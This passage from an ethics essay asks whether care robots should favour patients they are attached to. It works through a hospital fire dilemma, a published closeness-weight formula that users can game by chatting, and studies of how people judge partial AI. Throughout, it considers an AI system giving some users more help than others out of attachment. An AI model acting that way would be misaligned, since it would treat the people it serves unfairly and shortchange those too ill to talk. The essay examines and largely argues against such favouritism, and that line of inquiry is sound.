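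An agent that serves many people owes them fair treatment, though not necessarily identical treatment. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes trustees' duty of impartiality, which allows them to treat beneficiaries differently, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. By this standard, a robot may spend more time with a patient because she is sicker, but not because it has known her longer.

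A closeness weight also rewards whoever gets the most time with the agent. Cochinescu gives each user the weight:

$$g=\tau\,(1-e^{-d/12})$$

Here $d$ is the number of turns the user has taken, and $\tau$ is a "trust" score from 0 to 1. Trust rises by up to 0.04 per turn and never falls. Most of the rise depends on the length of the user's message, up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the rest on whether the message mentions something from the user's shared history with the agent.

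Suppose two patients each send 25 messages with no such mentions, one always writing 30 tokens and the other three. The first patient's trust reaches 0.7 and her weight 0.61, while the second's trust reaches 0.07 and his weight 0.06. The talkative patient counts ten times as much, and a patient too ill to talk counts for nothing. Anyone who understood the formula could also raise their weight by chatting. Cochinescu acknowledges the related problem that people often write shorter messages as they become closer.

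Human partiality also rests on a shared life. Friends depend on each other, and each loses something if the other dies. A robot's attachment may be only a record, which a technician could copy to another machine or attach to the wrong patient. Cochinescu tested a similar swap with simulated users and a small language model. When the program used another user's history instead of the right one, it kept about nine tenths of the measured difference between how it treated a known user and a stranger, so only about a tenth depended on whose history it was.

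The patient's attachment to the robot may still be real. She may trust it and be terrified if it turns away. An impartial robot can count that terror as a harm, just as it would count a stranger's. But the harm would have to be as bad as the loss of 1.6 lives to change the choice in the fire.

### What people accept from machines

People seem to expect AI to be impartial, but they don't always want it to be. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, yet 76.7% preferred the human. One of them explained that a machine wouldn't take his or her charm into account.

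In a second study, 369 people chose between an impartial AI and a biased human for decisions about jobs, loans and university places. When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when the bias was against them. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63% chose the AI. This suggests that the familiar patient might welcome a partial robot and the five strangers would not. Someone who didn't yet know which room they would be in would probably prefer an impartial robot. But the AI in this study was always impartial, so the study doesn't show how people would react to an AI that favours some people over others.

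In the rescue experiments reported in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people disapproved when a robot saved two drunk people who had caused an accident instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. If the same holds for attachment, people may forgive a nurse who runs to the patient she knows but condemn a robot that does the same.

Evidence is mixed on whether people find it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes studies in which they did, and another in which they judged both alike.

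Favouritism could also reduce the trust people now have in machines. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to let AI enforce moral rules than make moral decisions, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motives. An agent that gives extra weight to those it is close to might seem to have such motives.

### Attachment within a role

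A designer could allow the robot to favour someone only as part of its job, but roles can forbid partiality as well as permit it. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment in which people judged someone who could help either a distant relative or a stranger. They thought it morally better to help the relative when both were new neighbours, but better for a professor to help the stranger when both were students who wanted the professor's time. A hospital robot seems more like the professor, so its role may forbid partiality too.

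Still, there can be impartial reasons for giving each robot its own patient. Suppose six patients each have a robot that knows them. A robot has a 0.9 chance of saving its own patient and a 0.5 chance of saving somebody else's. If every robot goes to its own patient, they save 5.4 people on average, compared with 3 if the robots swap patients. Every patient benefits from this division of labour, even though the other five robots ignore them.

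This reason doesn't apply in the original fire, because there is only one robot and nobody else is coming for the five. The rule should therefore be "your own patient first, as long as somebody is looking after the others", and under it the robot goes to the five strangers. When the hospital reassigns the patient to another robot, the priority should pass to that robot too, whereas an attachment would stay with the old one.

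### Attachment under constraints

Cochinescu's program limits favouritism by giving every user a minimum of service. Only a fixed surplus, such as longer replies and more unprompted messages, is divided in proportion to each user's weight. In his example, a long-standing user has a weight of 0.77, a new one 0.03 and a third 0.25, so the first gets about 73% of the surplus and the new user about 3%. He also wants companies to disclose the favouritism, reduce it when a user shows signs of dependency, and never tie it to payment or engagement. So far, the program includes only the minimum and the limit on the surplus.

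This could work for conversation on an ordinary evening, when the robot has time left after meeting everyone's needs. It doesn't work in the fire, because rescue is part of any reasonable minimum and the robot can't provide it in both rooms. There is no surplus, so if attachment may influence only the surplus, the robot has to ignore attachment and go to the five. Cochinescu's tests don't cover such shortages. Strangers got exactly the same service as from the unmodified model, but only because the program sent identical prompts in both cases.

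A designer might instead limit the closeness weight. With a maximum of 2, the familiar patient is worth at most 1.8 in the fire, so the robot goes to the five strangers, who are worth 2.5. Three strangers, with the same 0.5 chance of getting them all out, would be worth only 1.5, and the robot would leave them. The limit prevents the most extreme favouritism, but the designer still has to justify letting three people die to save one.

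### Attachment as a tie-breaker

The most cautious option is to use attachment only to break ties. In the original fire, the robot would then go to the five. If the other room instead held one stranger with the same 0.9 chance as the patient, the robot would go to the patient. This wouldn't reduce the expected number of people saved, but the stranger could complain that the rule gave her no chance of being chosen.

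Using attachment to break ties becomes more unfair when the ties recur. Suppose two patients need company equally and the robot has one free hour every evening. If it always chooses the patient it is more attached to, she gets all 365 hours in a year, and each hour strengthens the attachment. Taking turns would be fairer. The robot can't take turns in a fire, but it could choose at random, which would give the patient it is attached to and the lone stranger an equal chance of being rescued.
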